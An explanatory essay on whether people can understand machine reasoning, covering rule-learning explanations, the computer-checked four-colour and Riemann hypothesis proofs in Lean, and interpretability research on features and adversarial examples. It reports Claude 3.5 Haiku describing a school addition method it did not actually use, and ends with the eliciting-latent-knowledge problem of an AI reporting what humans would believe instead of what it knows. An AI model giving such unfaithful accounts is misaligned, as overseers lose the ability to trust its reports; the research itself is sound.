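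Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported the first experiment on ultra-strong learning in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), using a program that learns logical rules from examples. Volunteers who saw only the examples could not work out the relation behind them, but volunteers who were given the program's definition could apply it correctly. The researchers concluded that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand. In another experiment, they found that people's understanding of a program depended on how complex it was and whether it contained invented terms with meaningless names.

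Some machine-written rules make people play worse. Ai, Muggleton and their colleagues invented the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island, or three with the same resource. The game is noughts and crosses, which the researchers disguised because many people in earlier trials already played it well.

A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. A player has a *pair* when they hold two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is free. The rule for winning in two is short. The player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves their opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. The rule for winning in three is to use a single pair to force the opponent's reply and then reach a position where the rule for two applies. Written out in full, that rule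 has seven parts.

The main comparison involved 58 volunteers with middling scores on a first test. Half studied example positions with the correct moves, and the other half also saw the program's rules, which the researchers had turned into English and pictures. The rules made no difference on positions that could be won in one move. On wins in two, people who had seen the rules did better (p = 0.028, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 3% of the time). On wins in three, their scores fell after they studied the rules (p = 0.005), and they did worse than people who had taught themselves.

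Ai and colleagues explain this with the idea of a *cognitive window*. A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and applying it is easier than working out the answer from scratch. When volunteers described their strategies, members of the general public rarely gave more than two parts of the longest rule, and students rarely gave more than four. Someone who remembers half of a rule may do worse than someone who just looks at the board. The student group had only 13 people, so the exact limits are very uncertain.

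This experiment also shows that an explanation can be harmful even when what it describes is quite easy. Winning the Island Game in three moves requires the same reasoning as winning noughts and crosses in three, and many adults can do that. People can see the lines on a noughts and crosses grid, but in the Island Game they have to remember which territories go together, and the seven-part rule gave them more to remember.

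Language models can write much more fluent explanations than a rule-learning program can, but fluency may not be enough to teach people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), researchers tried to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples. They compared people who taught themselves with people who read explanations from language models or experts, and concluded that the models' explanations were not yet good enough. Newer models might do better, and the same kind of experiment could test this.

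### Too long, too unfamiliar, or no pattern at all?

In the Island Game, length caused the difficulty. The concepts were simple, and people who failed with the rule could have succeeded with a better picture. AlphaZero's puzzles had solutions short enough for a grandmaster to read in a few minutes, but players found them difficult because their principles led them to other moves. Examples seem to have helped with that, at least for the few concepts that passed the filters. The researchers also point out that AlphaZero can calculate much more than a person can, and no lesson will transfer that ability.

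The 549-move win is the best candidate for reasoning that people cannot follow. Its length is only part of the difficulty. Patient players could go through all the moves in an afternoon, look up each one in the tablebase, and learn that every move was correct, but they still would not know what most of the moves were for. The tablebase also contains no concept that they lack, because a short program can generate it from the rules of chess, though only in trillions of steps.

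Players need principles that are few enough to remember, unlike the full table, and that pick out good moves without all of that program's calculation. Browne found enough of them to win with a queen against a rook. Roycroft found some for two bishops against a knight, but too few. For the longest wins there may be no such principles, because the correct move may depend on so many details that no summary could replace the table.

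Programmers could investigate this by looking for the smallest program that wins such endings without a tablebase or a deep search. If one fitted on a few pages, people would have something to learn from. If every attempt needed millions of stored numbers, that would suggest that no pattern is small enough for people to use, although somebody might still find one later.

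## What happens when a machine proves a theorem in a form nobody can read?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Mathematicians had to decide whether to trust part of the proof the way a chess player can trust a move looked up in a tablebase without knowing the move's purpose.

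### The four-colour theorem

The plan of their proof is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If it contains a country with only three neighbours, merge that country into one of them. The new map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. Now separate the country again. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country itself. The original map therefore needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption, so the smallest map that needs five cannot contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement *reducible* if it cannot appear in such a map.

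Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that each of the possible cases, up to five neighbours, is reducible. Eleven years passed before Percy Heawood noticed that the argument failed for five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of well over a thousand larger arrangements. They showed, largely by hand, that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that every arrangement on the list is reducible.

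The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changes what a proof is. Earlier proofs had been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could go through one and take it in as a whole. Nobody had done that with the computer's part. Tymoczko compared the situation to a story about Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. They check his proofs at first, but the proofs become too long for anyone to check, and the Martians start to justify theorems with the words "Simon says".

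Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that a proof need not be surveyable to be a proof. That seems right, since Kempe's argument was surveyable and wrong. But mathematicians still need some way to check a proof they cannot survey. Georges Gonthier provided one in 2005 by completing a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, including both the part Appel and Haken had checked by hand and the part they had checked by computer. Formal proofs used to be very slow to write. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of his own theorem about packing spheres took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

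Gonthier and Hales each started from an argument that people had already written. When Levent Alpöge released Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, there were 175,187 files of Lean code and no paper to start from.

### What the checkers certified

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof's 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users have built since 2017, has about 2.5 million lines.

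Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Alpöge used Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
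2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can process all of it without an error? Dozens of people had compiled it.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not an altered version? Two independent programs compared them and found that they matched.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in the checker? Lean's *kernel*, the part of the program that checks each step, accepted it. So did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

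The last question is serious because Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, its ability to reject false proofs. Two of the other checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, adding the conclusion as an axiom. One of the checkers Sutherland used checked the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes on a large machine.

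The proof could be wrong only if every one of these checkers missed the error, which is much less likely than a few referees missing an error in a long paper. Still, most people who believe the result are relying on somebody else's report. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider that he knows such a result until he has studied it.

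This sounds like "Simon says", except that the Martians could not build a second Simon to check the first. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat Sutherland's fastest check, and anyone who distrusts the checkers can write another.

### The lines that a person must read

A checker can establish that the code proves a particular formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. They can get this wrong. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right and compile. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his formal statement is false.

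The Riemann hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, written ζ(s). If s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend this function to every complex number except 1. In English, Mathlib's statement is:

If s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then s has real part ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what would happen without each condition. Without the one about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. David Loeffler left out the condition that s is not 1 when he first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. Because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, Mathlib's version of ζ(1) is about −0.977. The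 omission turned out to be harmless only because this arbitrary value is not 0. If it had been, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

Alpöge's code also proves the hypothesis for *Dirichlet L-functions*, which are related to the zeta function. To judge all the statements, a person has to read about twenty lines and either trust or examine Mathlib's definitions of the terms in them.

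Some statements are much harder to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. Other code proves less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results that autumn, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the main theorem of the accompanying paper.

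### Ninety-seven years of reading

A person reading one line a minute for eight hours every day would take about 97 years to read the 17 million lines.

A version in English would not necessarily help. Alpöge had Claude write one but decided against posting it. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then later called that figure a joke. Futurism reported in November 2026 that the English version was about 60,000 pages. Reading that many would take two years at ten pages an hour, and hardly anyone reads research mathematics that fast. But much of it may be detail that a mathematician would skip. For example, Alpöge noticed that the first theorem opened with an explanation that a real number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

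A long formal proof can also contain an argument that people already understand. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it follows a 1995 account by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which number theorists have studied for three decades. So the size of the Riemann code is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. Number theorists could not follow the code in November because nobody had written a similar account of its argument.

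### Looking for the ideas

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki began mapping the argument on the day of its release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) divides the argument into 14 components, which combine to show that a certain sum over the primes stays small.

A simple sum of this kind shows what the hypothesis has to do with primes. Choose a number y. For each prime power n up to y, take the natural logarithm of the prime it is a power of, multiply it by y/n − 1, and add up the results. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is about 9.114. The total that mathematicians expect is

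y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π,

where γ is about 0.577. For y = 10 this gives 9.092, so the error is about 0.023. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never gets much beyond 0.046√y, which is 0.146 in this case. A zero of the zeta function with a real part greater than ½ would eventually cause errors far larger than that.

As Naskręcki describes it, the proof has three steps:

- Take certain combinations of sums like this one, and show that they stay below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x for all x in some stretch from Y to Y^1.5. There must be such stretches arbitrarily far along the number line.
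- Show that a zero with a real part greater than ½ would break through the ceiling in one of these stretches. There can therefore be no such zero.
- Use the symmetry of the zeros. Apart from those at the negative even numbers, every zero to the left of ½ has a mirror image to the right, so there are none on the left either.

Specialists understand the second and third steps well. The difficulty is in proving that the ceiling exists.

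Alpöge traces that step to a method Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, even counting each repeated root as many times as it repeats. So if we can construct one in which every solution of the equation is a root repeated ten times, the equation has at most ten solutions.

Repeated roots are hard to imitate with whole numbers. The proof does it with *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

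An expert who hears this learns something about why the theorem is true, which a checker's result doesn't provide, but this falls far short of following the proof. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the chain uses, and that he released the argument before he had mastered what surrounds it. It is quite possible that nobody could follow the proof on 20 November.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo soon wrote a much longer guide with the help of three AI systems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but it proves none of the thirteen outright. A reader can therefore follow the outer parts of the argument and learn exactly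 what remains, but has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

Guides like this also need checking. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not match the written proof that came with it. Similarly, an explanation of the Riemann proof could contain a mistake even though the Lean proof is correct.

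Another obstacle is the range of mathematics involved. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* sorts the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof is spread over about 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps join different fields. Zador, who points out that he is not a mathematician, sorted the files automatically by their names and the names of the results in them. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of all the files, uses a different automatic method, which agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, also found that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that, so at first several specialists may each understand only part of the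 proof.

Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Thorne is an expert on automorphic forms and Galois representations, which are among the tools Naskręcki lists for the difficult first step.

### Why a shorter proof may be no easier to follow

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a new Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted it. At a line a minute, eight hours every day, a person could read it in 158 days. Five days earlier, reading the proof would have taken a lifetime. The shorter proof supports Alpöge's hunch that people will be able to simplify the argument enormously.

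But Sernau and his colleagues also released a second edition of about 300,000 lines, which they call the readable one. Compact proofs are shorter partly because they leave out things that would help a reader. A line of Lean may just instruct the program to work out a step, for example by running through every case. The program can do this, but the line contains no explanation for a person to read.

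A minute a line is also optimistic, because it assumes that the reader already knows what each line means. A reader who didn't know what a theta lift is would be stuck, like a reader of Zagier's one-sentence proof who doesn't know what an involution is, but would need years to learn. Even a reader who checked all 76,000 lines might not understand why the chain of lifts produces the ceiling, or know whether a shorter chain would have worked. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

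### AI proofs that people do understand

Aaronson has seen readers fare much better with another AI proof. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that he and Andris Ambainis had made. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 1 or −1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it.

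This matters because low-degree polynomials describe what a quantum computer can do when it reads only a few items of data. An ordinary computer can get a good estimate of such a polynomial's value by repeatedly reading the most influential variable that remains. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually cannot find the answer with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof had passed a check in Lean and that human experts had worked through and understood it.

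In October, Quanta Magazine reported that experts had unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. So people can follow at least some important proofs that an AI has found. For the Riemann hypothesis itself, experts started with far more material and no written explanation.

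### Has anyone solved the problem?

De Toffoli and Duede put the word "proof" in quotation marks when they write about Claude's result. They had explained why more fully in September, in *After Math* (2026), which distinguishes a logical notion of proof, which a mechanical check can satisfy, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that people can grasp, share and build on. The two used to go together, because no mathematician could construct an enormous logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. They consider a Lean proof a genuine contribution, but they say that without an intelligible proof it provides only an answer, like the 42 that the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to everything.

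They also think that an argument can fail in the opposite way, by conveying a grand idea without establishing that the result is true. A possible example appeared the day Alpöge released the Lean code. According to Torres, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had spent months on the draft, but within hours of the post, readers told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

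In their article on the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a proof is special because anyone can, in principle, check it without trusting anybody else. This is a weaker objection to the Lean code than they suggest, because a person with enough time could check the code by hand too. They argue more convincingly that checking it would not guarantee understanding.

The Lean and Mathlib communities have "full confidence" that the proof is correct, so mathematicians can already use the result. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller designed a test for prime numbers that depended on the generalised hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed, on the same assumption,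 that if a number n is not prime, some number up to 2(log n)² will show this in Miller's test. A 100-digit number therefore requires trying at most about 106,000 numbers. Programmers can now rely on this guarantee without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness cannot be separated like this, because people without understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Miller's test is an exception, because people had already asked the question. Cohn's point is stronger for questions that nobody has asked yet. Mathematicians hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show them how to tackle related problems, and they cannot learn that from a checker's verdict. Claude may be able to extend the proof by itself, but then people would have more results to digest.

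It therefore seems best to call the Riemann hypothesis settled, and to treat understanding the proof as a separate job that people can do more or less well. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they are, with the Riemann proof last. The first result, about an idealised fluid whose motion breaks down in a finite time, has a proof that people can read. The paper on the second, about a similar breakdown in a fluid with friction, has a broadly clear strategy but still needs proper writing up.

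Tao expects mathematicians to take some time to digest the argument, but adds that they at least have a human author to talk to. Alpöge can tell them how he and Claude arrived at it. They may have to ask Claude about the parts where Alpöge says Claude is the expert.

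## Do neural networks compute with concepts that people have?

Asking Claude about its own work helps only if Claude can report how it reached its answers. A neural network's developers can also examine its computation directly, because they can read every number in it. In the terms used earlier, the network may still be inscrutable to them even though it is not opaque.

### Features, circuits and interventions

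A neural network turns its input into a series of long lists of numbers. Each number comes from a *neuron*, which multiplies the numbers in the previous list by fixed weights, adds up the results, and usually passes on zero if the total is negative. Anyone could check this arithmetic, but a neuron rarely stands for a single thing. The same neuron may respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

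The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, two neurons could represent three features as the patterns (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). To read a feature, we multiply each neuron's value by the corresponding number in the feature's pattern and add the results. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and the network can ignore the negative ones. If the second and third are active together, their patterns add up to (−1, 0), and each feature reads only ½ instead of 1. So superposition works well only when few features are active at once.

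Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, analysed part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This network has 30 million features, few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by looking at texts that activate it, then traced which features strengthen or weaken others. Researchers call a group of features connected in this way a *circuit*.

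When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", for example, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". This explanation comes from the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by *intervention*, suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

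### A clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in much more detail how one small network computes. It learned to add on something like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 is 37 because 150 is 37 more than 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on sums it had not been trained on.

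The researchers had not given the network a method. They noticed that values inside it rose and fell in waves as the inputs increased, and found that it represented numbers as angles. In one of these waves, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn, so 100 lands at 140.2 degrees after 12 full turns, and 50 lands at 70.1 degrees after six. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is the angle for 37.

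The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles, so it combines them by a formula from school trigonometry. If w is 2π × 14/113, then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

For 100 and 50, this is −0.768 × 0.341 − 0.640 × 0.940, or about −0.864, the cosine of 210.3 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The network uses these two values to give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.

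One wave is not enough, because some wrong answers score nearly 1. The network therefore uses five, replacing the 14 in w with 35, 41, 42 and 52 in turn, and adds up the scores. If we count all five equally, some of the scores for 100 + 50 are:

| Answer | First wave only | All five waves |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

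No wrong answer scores higher than 53 does. The waves agree only at the correct answer, and elsewhere they partly cancel.

Nanda and her or his reader need not take this on trust, because the explanation makes predictions.

The network performed worse when the researchers removed any one of the five waves from its output, but removing everything except the five waves cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. The waves had been growing for thousands of passes before the network's answers to unseen sums improved, so the ability that seemed to appear suddenly had developed gradually.

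In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. They proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix in much the same way as the small network.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate the sum as near 92. The other path uses only the last digits and a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by as much as four without changing the answer.

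When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But they found that it had used the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. In this case, nobody could have discovered the model's method by asking it.

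The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in unexpected places, such as when the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

Few people would think of adding by either of these methods, but both are easy to follow once somebody has found them. They use angles, last digits and estimates, which people already understand. Other networks may rely on patterns that people have never noticed.

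### Evidence that people cannot see

Someone with access to an image classifier can often make it label a photograph of a dog as a cat by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. These altered pictures are called *adversarial examples*. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these small changes often alter real evidence about what is in the picture.

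They define a feature as any rule that gives each picture a number. If we label cats +1 and dogs −1, a feature is useful when its value multiplied by the label is positive on average. It is *robust* if that average stays positive even when an opponent makes the most damaging small change to every picture. A *non-robust* feature is useful but not robust. If the average for furriness is 2 and the opponent can lower it by at most 0.5, furriness is robust. A faint pattern with an average of 0.2 is non-robust, because the same opponent can lower its average to −0.3.

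To test whether networks learn from non-robust features, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network would put it in a different class, then labeled it as that class. In one version, every picture in a class got the same wrong label, so a person might see all the cats labeled "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones.

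The new network, trained with fixed wrong labels, classified 43.7% of the normal pictures correctly, when guessing would have given 10%. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have called normal cats deer. Training with random wrong labels gave 63.3%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% result is better evidence than the 63.3% result because random labels allow a little information from visible features to leak in, as Gabriel Goh pointed out. With fixed wrong labels, any such information would have led to wrong answers.

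Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this does not explain every adversarial example. He constructed some that fooled one network but fooled another in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. When he repeated the experiment with these pictures, the new network classified only 2.5% of normal pictures correctly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this and replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the original experiment and also treats the two kinds of adversarial example separately.

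Another objection is that the features are useful only for one kind of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as on pictures without labels. On this view the features are shortcuts, and we can learn little from them about what cats are like.

Superposition is another possible explanation. In the two-neuron example above, slightly raising the second and third features lowers the reading of the first. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks work this way on a much larger scale, by slightly changing many unrelated features that share neurons with the target. The change would then look like noise to people even if they could recognise each feature by itself. The two accounts may be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*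 (2026), training a network to resist attacks removes non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together.

People can understand brittle features, although Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features brittle and therefore incomprehensible to humans. For example, adding 1 to a number changes whether it is even, and children understand even numbers. People can also understand features they can't see. In a reply to the paper, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn from only the finest detail in pictures, the rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. People can't recognise a cat from that detail, but they can describe and measure it. The experiments are good evidence that networks use information our eyes miss, but much weaker evidence that they use ideas we couldn't grasp.

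### Telling men's eyes from women's

Doctors have long photographed the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, without being able to tell a man's from a woman's. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could. Given one photograph of each, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97). In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians trained a network without writing any code, and it correctly classified 78.6% of 252 photographs from an outside clinic. The clinicians knew of no differences between men's and women's retinas that it could be using.

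In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find differences between men's and women's retinas that a neural network uses, and to teach them to people. They trained a network to tell the two apart using about 3,300 photographs. Then they made heat maps of the areas that affected its decisions, and altered photographs so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The altered photographs suggested 14 differences. Nine of these appeared in 100 new photographs, and five held up in another 400. On average, the men's blood vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was also darker in men.

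The researchers then spent about 15 minutes training 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. Everyone looked at 100 pairs before and after the training and tried to choose the man's eye in each.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to take years to learn. In that study, novices did as well as professionals once somebody told them what to look for.

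It is less clear what the volunteers learned. Their training included 50 practice pairs with the right answers, and no group practised without hearing about the differences. The differences are also small. Men averaged about 351 vessel branches and women about 335, but individuals typically varied by about 60. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone using only a perfect count would choose correctly in about 58% of pairs. The volunteers probably combined several signs or learned others from the practice pairs.

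The network used to teach people was also fairly weak, with an AUC of 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. Since AUC measures success on pairs, people's scores can be compared with the network's, and they ended up roughly level. Nobody has taught people to match Poplin's network. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind such predictions as still elusive. Delavari and colleagues mention an earlier study that combined about 40 ordinary measurements of the retina and reached 77.9% accuracy, so familiar concepts are enough to predict sex fairly well. The best networks might have found a striking difference that everyone has missed, or they might add up thousands of faint ones. In the second case, people could understand each difference but never combine them by eye.

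### Do good models end up with the same concepts?

The AI researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a general reason to expect networks to share many of our concepts. It says that a few quantities often capture nearly everything about a system that affects things far away, so very different minds will learn to use the same quantities. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its effect on a thermometer across the room depends on only a few quantities, such as its temperature. AlphaZero provides some evidence for the hypothesis, since it developed many human chess concepts without seeing a human game.

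In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They argued that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. This similarity can be measured by comparing neighbours. Suppose one model's activations for a wolf are closest to those for a dog, a fox and a coyote, and another model's are closest to those for a dog, a fox and a sheep. Their overlap is two out of three. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grew as language models improved, but the best score between pictures and text was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining difference was noise or real disagreement.

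Larger models can also score higher on similarity by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) by shuffling the items to measure how much similarity remained without any real match. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared after the correction, while the growth in shared neighbours remained. The models became more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

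Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the growth in overall similarity, because of how it handles the best match among many layers. They conclude that broader convergence is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

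Some of the similarity does not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion adjustable numbers. On a standard measure, untrained models with random settings were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), presumably because they had similar designs. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and this similarity did not extend to the later steps that produce an answer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that two models' activations may match because of an accidental correlation without standing for the same thing.

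Even strong convergence among models would not show that they converge on human concepts. Nakkiran's standard adversarial examples fooled newly trained networks about half the time or more, and Ilyas and colleagues think this happens because different networks learn the same non-robust features. If so, networks can converge on patterns that people never notice.

The best evidence for shared concepts therefore compares models with people. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the features they grouped as multilingual were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. So it was using something close to the ordinary idea of an opposite, though this idea is very common and the model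 learned from human writing.

### When there may be no translation

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over a camera. The AI may have represented the theft in order to predict the picture, but the people watching see a diamond. The problem is how to train the AI to tell them whether the diamond is still there.

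People can only reward answers they can check. When the person is right, an AI that reports what it has represented will give the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe after looking at the pictures. Training on those cases does not distinguish between the two.

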